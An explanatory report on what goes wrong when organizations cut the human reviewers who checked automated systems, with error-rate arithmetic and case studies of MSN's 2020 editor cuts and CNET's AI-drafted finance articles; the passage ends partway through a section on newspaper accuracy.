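# What breaks when organizations remove the human reviewers who caught AI errors

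## What does a human reviewer add to an automated system?

Human review means having people check what an automated system produces or decides. Editors read machine-written articles, moderators look at social media posts that software has flagged, and caseworkers go through a file before a welfare agency demands money back. A *review layer* is the people who do this work, or the step at which they do it. Organizations add review layers because software makes mistakes, and they cut them because people are slow and expensive. News sites, social media platforms and welfare agencies have all made such cuts, and several learned only afterwards what errors their reviewers had been catching.

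### Where reviewers sit

Reviewers can work before publication, after it, or at appeal. Hospital dictation is a well-measured case of review before publication. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examines a process in which a doctor dictates a note and software turns the recording into text. Two people then review the text before the record is finished: a professional transcriptionist corrects it, and the doctor reads and signs it.

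Large platforms receive too many posts to review them all in advance, so they do much of their checking after publication. On Reddit, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), users report posts that they think break a community's rules, and a pattern-matching tool called AutoModerator flags others. Both go into one queue, where human moderators decide what stays. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation tools, describes two other designs. In one, a moderator sees the machine's confidence score when making a decision. In the other, only items close to the decision threshold go to a person. Sending people only the uncertain or high-stakes items is known as *selective routing*.

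Review at appeal starts only when somebody complains. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. Users had contested 165 million decisions, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), so about 30% of the challenges succeeded. The error rate among all decisions could be far lower, but it can't be calculated from these figures, which cover only contested decisions.

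### Two kinds of error

A spam filter can make two kinds of error. Sending a job offer to the junk folder is a *wrongful action*, or false positive, in which a system removes, accuses or penalizes when it should not. Letting a fake message from "your bank" into the inbox is a *missed violation*, or false negative, in which a system lets through what it should have stopped. Either becomes an *escaped error* once it has passed every check and reached the public or the person affected. Escaped errors can also multiply. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that doctors copy text from signed medical notes and other software summarizes it, so a small mistake in one note can compound across a patient's record.

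People who lose a post or an account have a reason to appeal, but a missed violation often has no obvious victim to complain. When a user does report one, the platform may refuse to act. Courthouse News reported that an appeals body outside the platforms reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 70% of them. The body also found that platforms had deleted legitimate posts. Users chose which cases to bring, so the 70% has the same limitation as the Commission's figures.

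Such records can still establish a minimum number of errors, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta. A platform that reverses a removal on the original evidence has conceded that the removal was wrongful. Successful appeals therefore give a minimum for wrongful removals, and confirmed user reports give a minimum for missed violations, even if the people who complain are unrepresentative. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. Unless many of the reversals were goodwill gestures or rested on new evidence, this shows without an audit that the platform has missed a target of at most 3% wrongful removals. A low count of reversals, however, doesn't show that few removals were wrongful, because most of the people affected may never appeal. Even at 99% precision,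 meaning that 99 removals in 100 are correct, a million removals include about 10,000 wrongful ones.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Let *e* be the share of items on which a system errs, and *d* the *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the review layer finds and stops. The share of items that go out with an error is then

*e* × (1 − *d*)

If an automated system processes 10,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of those errors stop 400 and miss 100. Without the reviewers, all 500 go uncaught.

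Now suppose the organization drops its reviewers because it has bought a better system that errs on only 2% of items. The new software makes fewer than half as many errors as the old, but 200 go uncaught, twice as many as before. The old system erred on 5% of items and reviewers caught 80% of those errors, leaving errors in 1% of items. A new system without reviewers would have to err on fewer than 1% of items to do better.

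The 80% is an assumption, and measured catch rates vary widely. Zhou and colleagues compared 217 medical notes, dictated in 2016, with careful transcripts of the original recordings. The software's drafts contained 8,161 errors, or 7.4 per 100 words. After the transcriptionists' edits, 461 errors remained, and after the doctors signed the notes, 328 remained. Together, the two groups removed 96% of the errors, so the software would have needed to become about 25 times more accurate before the hospitals could drop both without leaving more errors in the final notes. Speech recognition has improved a good deal since then. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which peer reviewers of medical research did much worse. A journal planted nine major errors in published trial reports and sent the reports to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of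 the errors on average, or 29%.

For a system that errs on 5% of 10,000 items, those catch rates would give the following:

| Catch rate | Errors that escape, out of 500 | Error rate a replacement must beat |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (medical dictation, both layers) | 20 | 0.2% |
| 80% (the example above) | 100 | 1% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.5% |
| 29% (the peer reviewers) | 355 | 3.6% |

If reviewers are as weak as those in the bottom row, switching to the 2% system and dropping the reviewers would be a clear improvement. An organization that does not know its reviewers' catch rate cannot tell which row applies to it.

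A single catch rate also does not show which errors people find. In the dictation study, errors involving clinical information made up 15.8% of the software's mistakes but 26.9% of those the transcriptionists missed, so the transcriptionists were better at fixing ordinary English than medical content. They still cut the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%, and the doctors then cut it to 7.8%. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, explains that omissions are harder to catch because a reader has to notice something that is not on the page. One also cannot simply multiply the catch rates of two layers measured separately, because two checkers may tend to miss the same items (*correlated errors*).

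### "Fewer mistakes than humans"

Companies that replace reviewers with AI often compare the two directly. In November 2026, Meta told the *Guardian* that its newest moderation systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta reported a wider gap for posts soliciting sex, with the AI catching more than twice as much violating content as people did and making over 60% fewer mistakes.

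Comparing an AI with a human reviewer makes sense if they are alternatives for the same job, but often the two worked together. Meta had for years used AI to detect spam and abuse at scale while also paying contractors to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Where a moderator checked what software had already judged, the new AI has to outperform the software and the moderator combined.

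An AI can make fewer mistakes than a human moderator working alone but more than the moderator and older software make together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the moderator alone makes mistakes on 3% of items and a new AI makes 13% fewer, for an error rate of 2.6%. If the old software made mistakes on 5% of items and the moderator caught 80% of them, the two together let through errors on 1% of items. Replacing both with the new AI would result in 2.6 times the error rate.

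Meta's published percentages compare AI with people, so they can't show whether that has happened at Meta. Meta also writes that it deploys a model only once it consistently outperforms the company's "current methods of content enforcement". That would be the right comparison if "current methods" means software and reviewers together. Where moderators handled user reports that no software had judged first, it is fair to compare the AI with a moderator alone.

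### What review costs

Reviewers also introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues needed a separate category for spelling mistakes that transcriptionists made while correcting the software's output. A more worrying problem is *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video ads with an AI checker's findings on screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about how the product looked, but blind labels showed that 46% of such findings were correct, so the reviewers very probably endorsed many false alarms.

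The formula can account for this. If reviewers wrongly change a share *f* of the items that the system got right, the total error rate becomes *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the running example, reviewers who spoil just 1% of the correct items stop 400 errors and create 95, leaving 195, which is barely better than the 2% system with no reviewers. If they spoil 2%, the organization is better off using the 2% system without reviewers.

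In the ad study, one review costs roughly $1.00 to $1.40, at $20 an hour. Checking 10,000 items therefore costs $10,000 to $14,000, or $25 to $35 for each of the 400 errors caught. With the 2% system, the same reviewers catch only 160 errors, at $63 to $88 each. So an organization pays more per error caught as its software improves. Eighty-eight dollars is a lot to pay for catching a misspelled caption, but very little for catching a false accusation of fraud.

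Review also takes time. In the dictation study, the transcriptionist returned the median note in about an hour, and the doctor then took almost a day to sign it. One doctor took 146 days. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that some moderation labels on the social network Bluesky appeared within seconds, probably applied by software, while others took hours or days, which suggests that people applied them. A day's delay may leave a scam link unlabeled for most of the time it is useful to the scammer.

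Finally, review work harms some of the people who do it. Moderators make thousands of decisions about material that includes violence and abuse, and *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes how that exposure can affect their wellbeing. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) names this harm alongside cost as a reason to automate, even though the professional reviewers it tested were more accurate than the AI models of the time.

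### Four ways to lose a review layer

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, a comparison that has become standard in safety research. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. When Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, asked 85 people who knew the model how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers are right. Reason also remarks that successful outcomes rarely attract attention, which may help explain why managers underrate a slice that is working.

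An organization can remove the layer of human review entirely. Agarwal and colleagues describe moderation as having largely reached this point, with software deciding essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person, and people measuring quality instead. A *sample audit*, in which people check a random sample of decisions, estimates how many errors escape but stops only the few in the sample.

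Job cuts can also thin the layer of human reviewers. Dupré writes that Meta employees told the *Guardian* of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. If half the reviewers check half the items as carefully as before, the catch rate in the running example drops from 80% to 40%, and the number of missed errors rises from 100 to 300. The remaining reviewers might instead rush through everything. Reason counts understaffing and time pressure among the "latent conditions" that can lie dormant for years before they contribute to an accident.

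A third possibility is to move the work to someone else, such as a business partner, the users, or the person the system accuses. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), who moderates a history forum on Reddit, describes how unpaid moderators have had to spot AI-written posts since ChatGPT appeared. When the accused have to catch the errors themselves, the catch rate depends on who appeals. If one in five wrongly accused people appeals and 90% of those win, only 18% of the wrongful accusations are corrected, even if the hearings are fair.

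An organization can also keep its reviewers but reduce their work to *nominal review*, which exists on paper but lacks the time, information or authority to catch errors. This is hard to see from outside because the staff and the procedure are still there. Doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written clinic notes unedited, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, but some of those notes may have needed no editing. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors who use such tools, 16% reported correcting a tenth or less of the documentation, but it too may have needed little correction. Review is easier to judge when a draft contains a known error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who wrote their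 notes from that draft, five deleted the false entry and the least experienced signed off on it.

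## What happened when MSN replaced its news editors?

In 2020 Microsoft dismissed many of the editors who chose the news on MSN, its web portal, and gave much of their work to software. Over the next three years MSN featured several false or offensive items that its former editors had been responsible for keeping out. Microsoft lost its human review in stages, as it let some reviewers go, left others unable to stop a story, and later made outside publishers responsible for much of the checking.

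### What the editors did

MSN mostly republishes articles from other news organizations and shares the advertising revenue with them. Many readers see it without choosing to, because it opens by default in Microsoft's Edge browser.

Microsoft (2018) described how the site worked before the cuts. Publishers sent in more than 100,000 items a day. Software sorted them by topic, freshness and likely popularity, and suggested photos. More than 800 editors in 50 locations then picked the top stories. That is about 125 items a day per editor, even with everyone working every day, so the editors could hardly have read everything carefully. But they only had to check what they wanted to feature. Bryan Joiner, who edited the MSN Money section, recalls in Vice's *The Robots Microsoft Assigned to Do My Job Can’t Do It* that so much material came in that he could always replace an article that an editor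 wanted taken down.

In Britain, the news agency PA Media employed 27 journalists to run MSN's pages. They chose stories and pictures, wrote headlines and decided where each item went, according to *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI* (Tobitt, 2020). Their rules were stricter than those of most newspapers. For example, they could not use pictures of terrorists or crime scenes, because a five-year-old might open the browser. A *Guardian* report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*, adds that the team avoided untrustworthy stories and tried to offer a spread of political opinion.

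### The cuts of 2020

*Microsoft News Shifts to an AI-driven System of Picking Stories* (Moses, 2020) reports that in late May 2020 Microsoft ended the PA contract and let go all of its American contract editors, about 50 people. Six weeks later, Microsoft cut dozens of full-time MSN staff, many of them senior, according to *Microsoft jettisons dozens of full-time MSN jobs in favor of artificial intelligence* (Baker). Microsoft said that it regularly evaluates its business and that the pandemic did not cause the contractor cuts.

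These figures account for well under half of the 800 editors. The *Guardian* reported "hundreds" of dismissals worldwide, but Microsoft has never published a total. O'Sullivan and Gordon report in *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff* that the company refused to answer when CNN asked in 2023 how many editors, if any, still worked on the site. Microsoft later told the *New York Times* that it used both automated systems and human review. So the review layer clearly shrank, but it is unclear by how much.

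The American contractors earned around $35 to $40 an hour, according to Moses. If all 50 worked full time, or about 2,000 hours a year, their wages would have come to between $3.5 million and $4 million a year. Microsoft paid publishers worldwide an average of more than $150 million a year in the four years to 2018, so these editors' wages were a small part of the cost of running the site.

The software took over choosing stories and, at least in part, pictures. Microsoft declined to explain the software to The Batch, but the newsletter's *Algorithms Choose the News* cites research papers in which the company's scientists describe systems for matching readers with news. One system scores each article by how likely a given reader is to click on it. Microsoft may not have used that system on MSN, but a similar one could have given a high score to a false story that readers were likely to click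 on.

There had been some warning. The British team had already tried the software on less popular sections, such as property and cars, and one journalist told Tobitt that it sometimes chose unsuitable stories. Joiner writes that Microsoft had cut editors before in favor of automation, then hired some back when it found it had gone too far. But some of the insiders who criticized the 2020 cuts admitted to Moses that most readers might not notice any difference.

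### The wrong singer

About a week after news of the cuts, MSN's software picked an article about the racism that Jade Thirlwall of the British pop group Little Mix had experienced, but the photo beside it showed her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock. Both women are mixed-race, and Thirlwall complained on Instagram that people confused them all the time.

Microsoft first said only that it had replaced the picture. It later explained, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI journalists confuse mixed-race Little Mix singers on MSN homepage*, that it had been testing a feature that chose an alternative image from the original article's page instead of defaulting to the first photo. The feature paired the headline with a picture of the wrong singer, and Microsoft denied that bias was the cause. If Microsoft's explanation is right, the software did not check who was in the picture, and an editor who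 knew the band would have seen the mistake at a glance.

Human editors make this mistake too. Joiner says he made it more times than he could count, but usually caught it because he kept rechecking his pages. He thinks the Little Mix error would have gone unnoticed 99 times out of 100 before the cuts. It became news because reporters had just learned that software was replacing the editors.

MSN still had editors when the wrong photo went out, because the contractors in both countries had several weeks left in their jobs. But they had lost control over what the site published. According to a *Guardian* report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, they could not stop the software from selecting stories from other news sites. Managers told them to watch for the *Guardian*'s article about the photo and delete it if the software published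 it, but warned that the software might override the deletion and try to publish the article again.

Previously, editors had to approve a top story before it ran. Now the software could publish one unless somebody noticed and removed it, and even then it might come back. Review had become nominal, because the editors knew enough to catch an error but lacked the authority to stop it. A few employees still oversaw the homepage after the July cuts, but a former colleague told Baker they were there mainly to prevent more embarrassments like the Little Mix photo.

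### False stories from other publishers

Microsoft renamed its news service Microsoft Start in 2021, though readers still found it at MSN.com. In August 2023 the homepage featured a story falsely claiming that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for victims of the Maui wildfire. *Video doesn’t show President Joe Biden dozing during event* (Tuquero, 2023) found that the clip behind the claim showed Biden blinking and nodding while someone spoke.

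A month later, MSN ran an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". In *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player “Useless”*, Tangermann traced the obituary to a partner called Race Track, which appeared to have copied a report by the celebrity news site TMZ and swapped many words for synonyms. The obituary said Hunter had "handed away" after he "performed in 67 video games". MSN deleted the Race Track articles that Tangermann had identified, but at first kept publishing new ones. Microsoft said it cared about the accuracy of its partners' content and was improving its systems for catching inaccurate information.

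In October MSN republished a false claim that Dean Preston, an elected city supervisor in San Francisco, had resigned after criticism from Elon Musk. The story came from BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong news site that used an AI tool to paraphrase other outlets' articles. According to 48 Hills (2023), BNN's corrected version acknowledged that Preston had only stopped using Twitter.

In each case the software selected an article that was already wrong. Anyone who read the headline of the Hunter obituary would have rejected it, and the British team used to write its own headlines. The Preston story was harder to catch because it looked like ordinary political news. An editor would have had to call Preston's office or know enough about BNN to avoid it. Avoiding a bad source is much quicker than checking each of its stories, and it works even when an editor doesn't know that a particular story is false.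 Ryn Pfeuffer, a contractor who lost her job in the 2020 cuts, told O'Sullivan and Gordon that her team would never have featured such sites prominently.

Another BNN story that October reported the trial of an unnamed Irish broadcaster for alleged sexual misconduct. It carried a photo of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish broadcaster who had nothing to do with the case. The story stayed for hours on the page that Edge opened by default in Ireland, according to Hill and Hsu, who investigated BNN for the *New York Times* in 2024. Fanning sued both BNN and Microsoft for defamation. Microsoft did not comment on the case but said it had ended its license with BNN. In 2018 Microsoft had advertised "editors with local expertise", and an Irish editor would very probably have recognized Fanning. A careful editor anywhere would have asked why the story had a photo at all, since the press could not legally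 name the man on trial.

### Microsoft's own travel guide and polls

Two other failures in 2023 began inside Microsoft. In August it published a travel guide to Ottawa under the byline "Microsoft Travel", and the third of its 15 attractions was the Ottawa Food Bank, a warehouse that doesn't serve the public directly. The entry read, "Consider going into it on an empty stomach." The line seems to be a botched rewrite of text on the charity's website, where the charity asks readers to imagine facing life's difficulties while hungry, according to CBC's *Microsoft pulls article recommending Ottawa Food Bank to tourists* (2023). The guide also used a photo of the Rideau River for the Rideau Canal and a photo of the canal for a wildlife park in Quebec.

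Microsoft removed the guide and blamed "human error". It said that "algorithmic techniques with human review" had produced the text, and that neither a large language model nor an "unsupervised AI" was responsible. If so, the problem was ineffective review, as at CNET, rather than a lack of reviewers. A reviewer needed no special knowledge to see that "Parliament Hills" was wrong or that the joke about hunger was in terrible taste.

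Microsoft took down a series of travel articles that week, according to a Business Insider piece summarized in beSpacific's *Microsoft removed a set of bizarre travel articles made with ‘algorithmic techniques’*. Nathan McAlone, who wrote the Business Insider piece, pointed to nonsense in several of the articles and questioned whether people had really reviewed them. One tired editor might explain a single bad article, but not several. Either nobody reviewed them, or the review was so weak that it repeatedly missed obvious mistakes.

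In late October MSN republished a *Guardian* article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software added a poll that asked, "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" Readers could choose murder, accident or suicide. Some readers mistakenly assumed that the *Guardian* had written the poll and called for the reporter to be fired, according to Information Age's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article*.

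Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, complained in writing to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll could distress James's family and had damaged the reputations of the newspaper and its reporter. She reminded him that the *Guardian* had already asked Microsoft not to use experimental generative AI on its journalism. She also wrote that readers had almost no way to tell which features on the site Microsoft's AI had produced, and that she wanted them clearly labeled.

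Microsoft switched off its polls on all news articles and promised to investigate. Switching them off was more thorough than deleting one article because it ended this type of error on news stories. A competent editor would have stopped the poll, but it is less clear that the 2020 cuts removed a check on polls. Descriptions of the editors' work mention stories, headlines, pictures and layout, but not polls. Microsoft may simply have added a new feature without assigning anyone to review its output.

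### How much can the cuts explain?

Nobody outside Microsoft has counted MSN's errors before and after the cuts. At the 2018 rate, publishers sent in more than 36 million items a year, so a handful of notorious failures is little evidence of how often the site went wrong. The failures were also found by outsiders, such as Thirlwall, who complained about her own photo, and the technology writer Paris Marx, who drew attention to the Ottawa guide. People might have found mistakes in 2018 too if they had been looking as hard. Unreliable partners were not new either. Joiner recalls that financial publishers licensed by MSN had once run articles by writers paid to move stock prices.

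The front page also changed. Microsoft told O'Sullivan and Gordon that it began moving in 2020 to a "personalized feed", in which an algorithm selects stories to suit each reader's interests. One editor can check a front page that everybody sees, but no editorial staff could approve a different page for each of millions of readers. Microsoft could still have kept enough people to do one of the old checks, which was approving the publishers whose stories the algorithm was allowed to use.

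The supply of bad articles probably grew, too. Race Track and BNN could turn out rewritten stories far faster than a conventional newsroom, and that would have been hard for the old editors to handle. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, as in the earlier example of a halved staff, three times as many errors get through. If the share of bad articles also doubled, six times as many would get through, and the cuts would explain only part of the rise. Nobody has the figures to make this calculation for MSN.

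The case against the cuts is strongest for the stories from dubious publishers. Pfeuffer and Joiner, who had both lost their jobs, may overrate their old work, but the *Guardian* reported in May 2020, before any of these failures, that MSN's editors kept untrustworthy stories off the site. The evidence is weaker for the Ottawa guide, which Microsoft says a person reviewed, and for the poll.

### A promise from the publishers

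Microsoft now has a written rule about human review in its undated *MSN AI content policy*, which bans "unreviewed AI-generated content" from the site, with "very limited exceptions" that it doesn't spell out. Partners must guarantee by contract that they will not supply any. If Microsoft suspects a violation, it assesses the article, may demote or remove it, and can suspend or drop the partner. Microsoft recommends labels on AI-assisted articles but doesn't yet require them.

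Microsoft defines review loosely. It counts an article as AI-assisted, and therefore allows it, if a person "reviewed, approved, and/or edited" what the AI wrote. It also asks for "material human intervention" and the same care that publishers take with other work, but it sets no minimum for checking facts, sources or pictures. A publisher could plausibly claim to comply by having someone approve articles without checking them.

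Microsoft also forbids partners to use AI to rephrase published articles and run them under a different byline or brand, and this rule may do more good. It covers BNN's basic method and, if Tangermann is right about the copying, Race Track's too. Microsoft could drop a publisher for breaking it without having to prove that any particular story is false.

Overall, though, the policy moves review to the publishers and does not restore it at MSN. The old editors gave each featured story a second check by people outside its publisher. The guarantee adds little at a newspaper like the *Guardian*, which already has editors. It matters most for a publisher with weak editing, but that publisher's guarantee is also the hardest to trust. Microsoft says it considers professional standards when it evaluates new and existing partners, which could replace some of the old vetting of sources, but it doesn't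 say who does these evaluations or how often.

A publisher's guarantee also can't prevent errors that Microsoft adds later. MSN's own software added both the wrong Little Mix photo and the poll on James's death to articles that other people had written. And a rule about AI doesn't stop a person from writing a false story about Biden.

BNN had people checking its AI's work. Hemin Bakir, a journalist who worked there, told Hill and Hsu that staff at first had to "validate" the rewritten articles by looking for errors. Then the tool began producing hundreds and eventually thousands of stories a day, far more than they could read. BNN's founder told Bakir to concentrate on stories that had many readers, such as those on MSN. This was a form of selective routing, but it sent stories to a checker after many people had already read them. BNN could not honestly have given the guarantee that Microsoft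 now requires, because nobody was checking many of its stories, but if BNN had given it anyway, Microsoft would have had to discover that it was false.

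## Why did errors get past the editors at CNET and other newsrooms?

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology news site, began using AI to draft articles about personal finance. It later corrected more than half of them. CNET said that a human editor had reviewed and modified every article, though Futurism's *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023) suggested that the company had published them "without ever really scrutinizing" them. If CNET's account is true, it had human reviewers who missed the errors, whereas MSN had let many of its reviewers go.

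### One editor and a machine

Connie Guglielmo, then CNET's editor-in-chief, described the process in a statement that CNET published in January 2023. An editor prepared an outline, the company's own AI tool wrote a draft, and the editor then expanded and edited it. Editors also had a plagiarism checker.

In most newsrooms a reporter writes a story and somebody else edits it, so two people have a chance to notice a mistake. Guglielmo's account of CNET mentions only editors, who helped compose the articles and also checked them. CNET did without the reporter, so its editors received drafts that no reporter had rechecked. Scott Maier, who studies newspaper accuracy at the University of Oregon, writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence, and that they also fall when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable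 for mistakes.

The number of AI articles probably didn't overwhelm CNET's editors. The site published 77 in about ten weeks, or one or two a day, which was about 1% of everything on the site. At BNN, by contrast, the software produced far more stories than the staff could read.

### The $10,300 mistake

The best-known error appeared in an explainer called "What Is Compound Interest?". According to Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), the article told readers that if they deposited $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded once a year, they would earn $10,300 in the first year. The standard formula for the balance after *t* years is

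*P* × (1 + *r*/*n*)^(*n* × *t*)

where *P* is the deposit, *r* is the yearly interest rate and *n* is the number of times a year that the bank adds interest. With *P* = $10,000, *r* = 0.03 and both *n* and *t* equal to 1, the balance is $10,300. But $10,000 of that is the saver's own money, so the saver earns $300. The article gave the right balance and then called it earnings, which overstated them 34 times.

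The article also said that a $25,000 car loan at 4% costs "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". Borrowers normally pay interest only on what they still owe, which shrinks with each payment. On a five-year loan with equal monthly payments, they would pay about $916 in interest in the first year and $2,625 in total, not the $5,000 that $1,000 a year would add up to. The article further claimed that a one-year certificate of deposit, which locks up savings for a fixed period, compounds only once. Futurism quickly found one that compounded daily and another that compounded monthly.

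An editor could have caught the first mistake just by reading the sentence slowly, because money doesn't double in a year at 3%. Catching the second required knowing how loans work, and catching the third required looking up what banks offer. Guglielmo had promised that editors with "topical expertise" had fact-checked every article, and such an editor should have caught at least the first two. The lapse is harder to excuse because CNET published the article on the same day Guglielmo publicly defended the program, and she highlighted the article in her defense.

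### CNET checks again

Outsiders discovered both the program and its errors. Gael Breton, a marketing executive, pointed out the AI labels on Twitter in January 2023, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). The byline read "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that "automation technology" had produced the article. Futurism then read the compound-interest explainer closely and asked CNET about the three mistakes.

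CNET fixed the errors and added a correction that listed five errors, according to Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*. It also put a warning on almost all of its 77 AI articles, paused the tool and had its personal finance team recheck all the articles.

CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, according to The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories*. Guglielmo wrote that a "small number" needed substantial correction, while "several" had minor problems such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. A "handful" contained copied wording. The 53% therefore includes articles with no factual error. She did not say how many articles fell into each group, as CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* points out, so nobody outside CNET can say how many had a serious error.

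We also can't tell from the 53% how careful the editors were, because CNET never said how many errors the drafts contained. Suppose editors catch each error 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. The probability that they catch every error in a draft with *n* errors is then 0.8^*n*, which is 51% for three errors and 41% for four. So if each draft had three or four errors, decent editors would still have left about half the articles flawed. But if each draft had just one error, the editors caught fewer than half of the errors.

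The recheck suggests that the editors could have done better. The team that had let these errors through found them within nine days of the first correction, once management told it to look. Futurism had already pointed out some of the problems, but for most of the 41 articles, the team seems to have known enough to catch the errors before publication and probably lacked the time or attention to do so.

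### Who was to blame?

Guglielmo said the copied wording may have gotten through because the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or because the checker had missed sentences that closely resembled the originals. Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) took this as blaming the editor.

The examples suggest that the checking software failed at least as much as the editors did. Where Forbes Advisor had written that overdraft fees "need not be the norm", CNET's article said they "don't have to be a common consequence". A checker that looks for identical wording could easily miss that, and an editor would recognize it only after reading the Forbes article. Harrison Dupré reports in *CNET’s Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content* that Red Ventures, which owned CNET, later replaced the checker with one it described as more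 accurate. The company would have had little reason to do that if its managers had blamed only careless editors.

Current and former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge put more of the blame on Red Ventures. They said that few people outside the small personal finance team understood the tool or the human workflow around it, and that some staff could not tell AI articles from their colleagues' work. Rae Hodge, a senior editor, wrote in a farewell email that a cybersecurity newsletter had carried unlabeled AI text with errors that "could cause direct harm to readers". If Hodge was right, the problem was not limited to the 77 articles.

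Several rounds of layoffs in 2022 had also cut dozens of jobs, including some on the copy teams, which traditionally do the last check before publication. The Verge doesn't report whether those copy editors had ever handled the personal finance articles. If they had, CNET had lost a layer of review, and its case is closer to MSN's than Guglielmo's account suggests.

CNET could have afforded more careful checking. Red Ventures designed such articles to rank highly on Google and earned a commission when a reader signed up for a credit card through a link. The Verge cites estimates of around $250 per sign-up, and one of up to $900. At $40 an hour, the top rate for MSN's American contractors, $250 would have paid for about six hours of an editor's time. But an article could earn the commission even if its explanation was wrong.

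### Editing a draft that nobody reported

None of this explains how an editor could read that $10,000 would earn $10,300 and leave it in. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Washington Post that if the editors had checked the articles, this was "primarily an editorial failure". He wondered whether the AI's authoritative tone had made them less careful. Futurism compared them to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose focus when they have nothing to do. Experiments in other settings have measured automation bias, but nobody has published a study of CNET's editors, so both explanations are guesses. The comparison with drivers is also imperfect, because CNET's editors had to prepare outlines and expand drafts.

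An editor also has less to go on with a machine's draft than with a colleague's. If a reporter's story contains an odd claim, the editor can ask where it came from and look at the notes or recording. After a few months, the editor knows which reporter is bad at percentages and which one misspells names. No editor can read every sentence with the same suspicion, so knowing this helps them decide what to check most closely.

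CNET's editors could not check the software's articles against interviews or notes, because there were none. A person who writes clearly about loans has usually understood them, but the software's prose was just as smooth when it was wrong. The software could also make a mistake in the easiest part of an article. An editor who cannot tell which sentences are risky has to check all of them or leave errors in, and checking them all can take about as long as writing the article.

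When a story has a real person behind it, an editor who doubts the story can investigate the writer and may find other falsehoods. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, became suspicious of a freelancer's pitch, investigated the writer, and discovered that the freelancer had been publishing fake stories in major news outlets.

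The lack of a reporter explains some of CNET's errors better than others. An honest reporter could have told the editor which articles a passage drew on, which would have exposed the copied wording. But the editor could have seen that the $10,300 figure was wrong without a reporter, notes or a track record.

### CNET's new rules

Red Ventures first planned to add more checks. Harrison Dupré, who obtained a recording of an internal meeting, reports that managers promised links to sources in the AI's drafts and a board of experts to fact-check every AI article. Lance Davis, a vice president, would review each one before publication. The links were probably the most useful idea, because they would let an editor compare the draft with its sources. A final review by one executive responsible for three websites could easily become a formality as the number of articles grew. Davis admitted that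 experts had so far reviewed "most" of the AI articles at Bankrate, a sister site, "but not all of them".

In June 2023 CNET published a policy (CNET, 2023) promising that AI would not write complete stories and that a person would edit everything. Guglielmo had already said that a person edited each of the 77 articles. The bigger change was that AI text would now come from CNET's own data or earlier articles, or else an editor would carefully fact-check it.

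In one example, the tool took internet speeds and prices in Bismarck, North Dakota, from a database, and a staff writer checked and expanded the draft. The writer could compare each number with the database, which served as the reporter's notes. By July 2024, CNET said it was no longer actively publishing new articles under the tool's byline.

### How accurate are ordinary newspapers?

A site that has to correct 53% of its articles has a high error rate, but newspapers make many mistakes too. In the largest American study, Maier's team took 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and sent each one to a person the reporter had used as a source. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the 3,287 people who replied found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, or 61% when subjective errors, meaning information that is accurate but misleading,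 are also counted.

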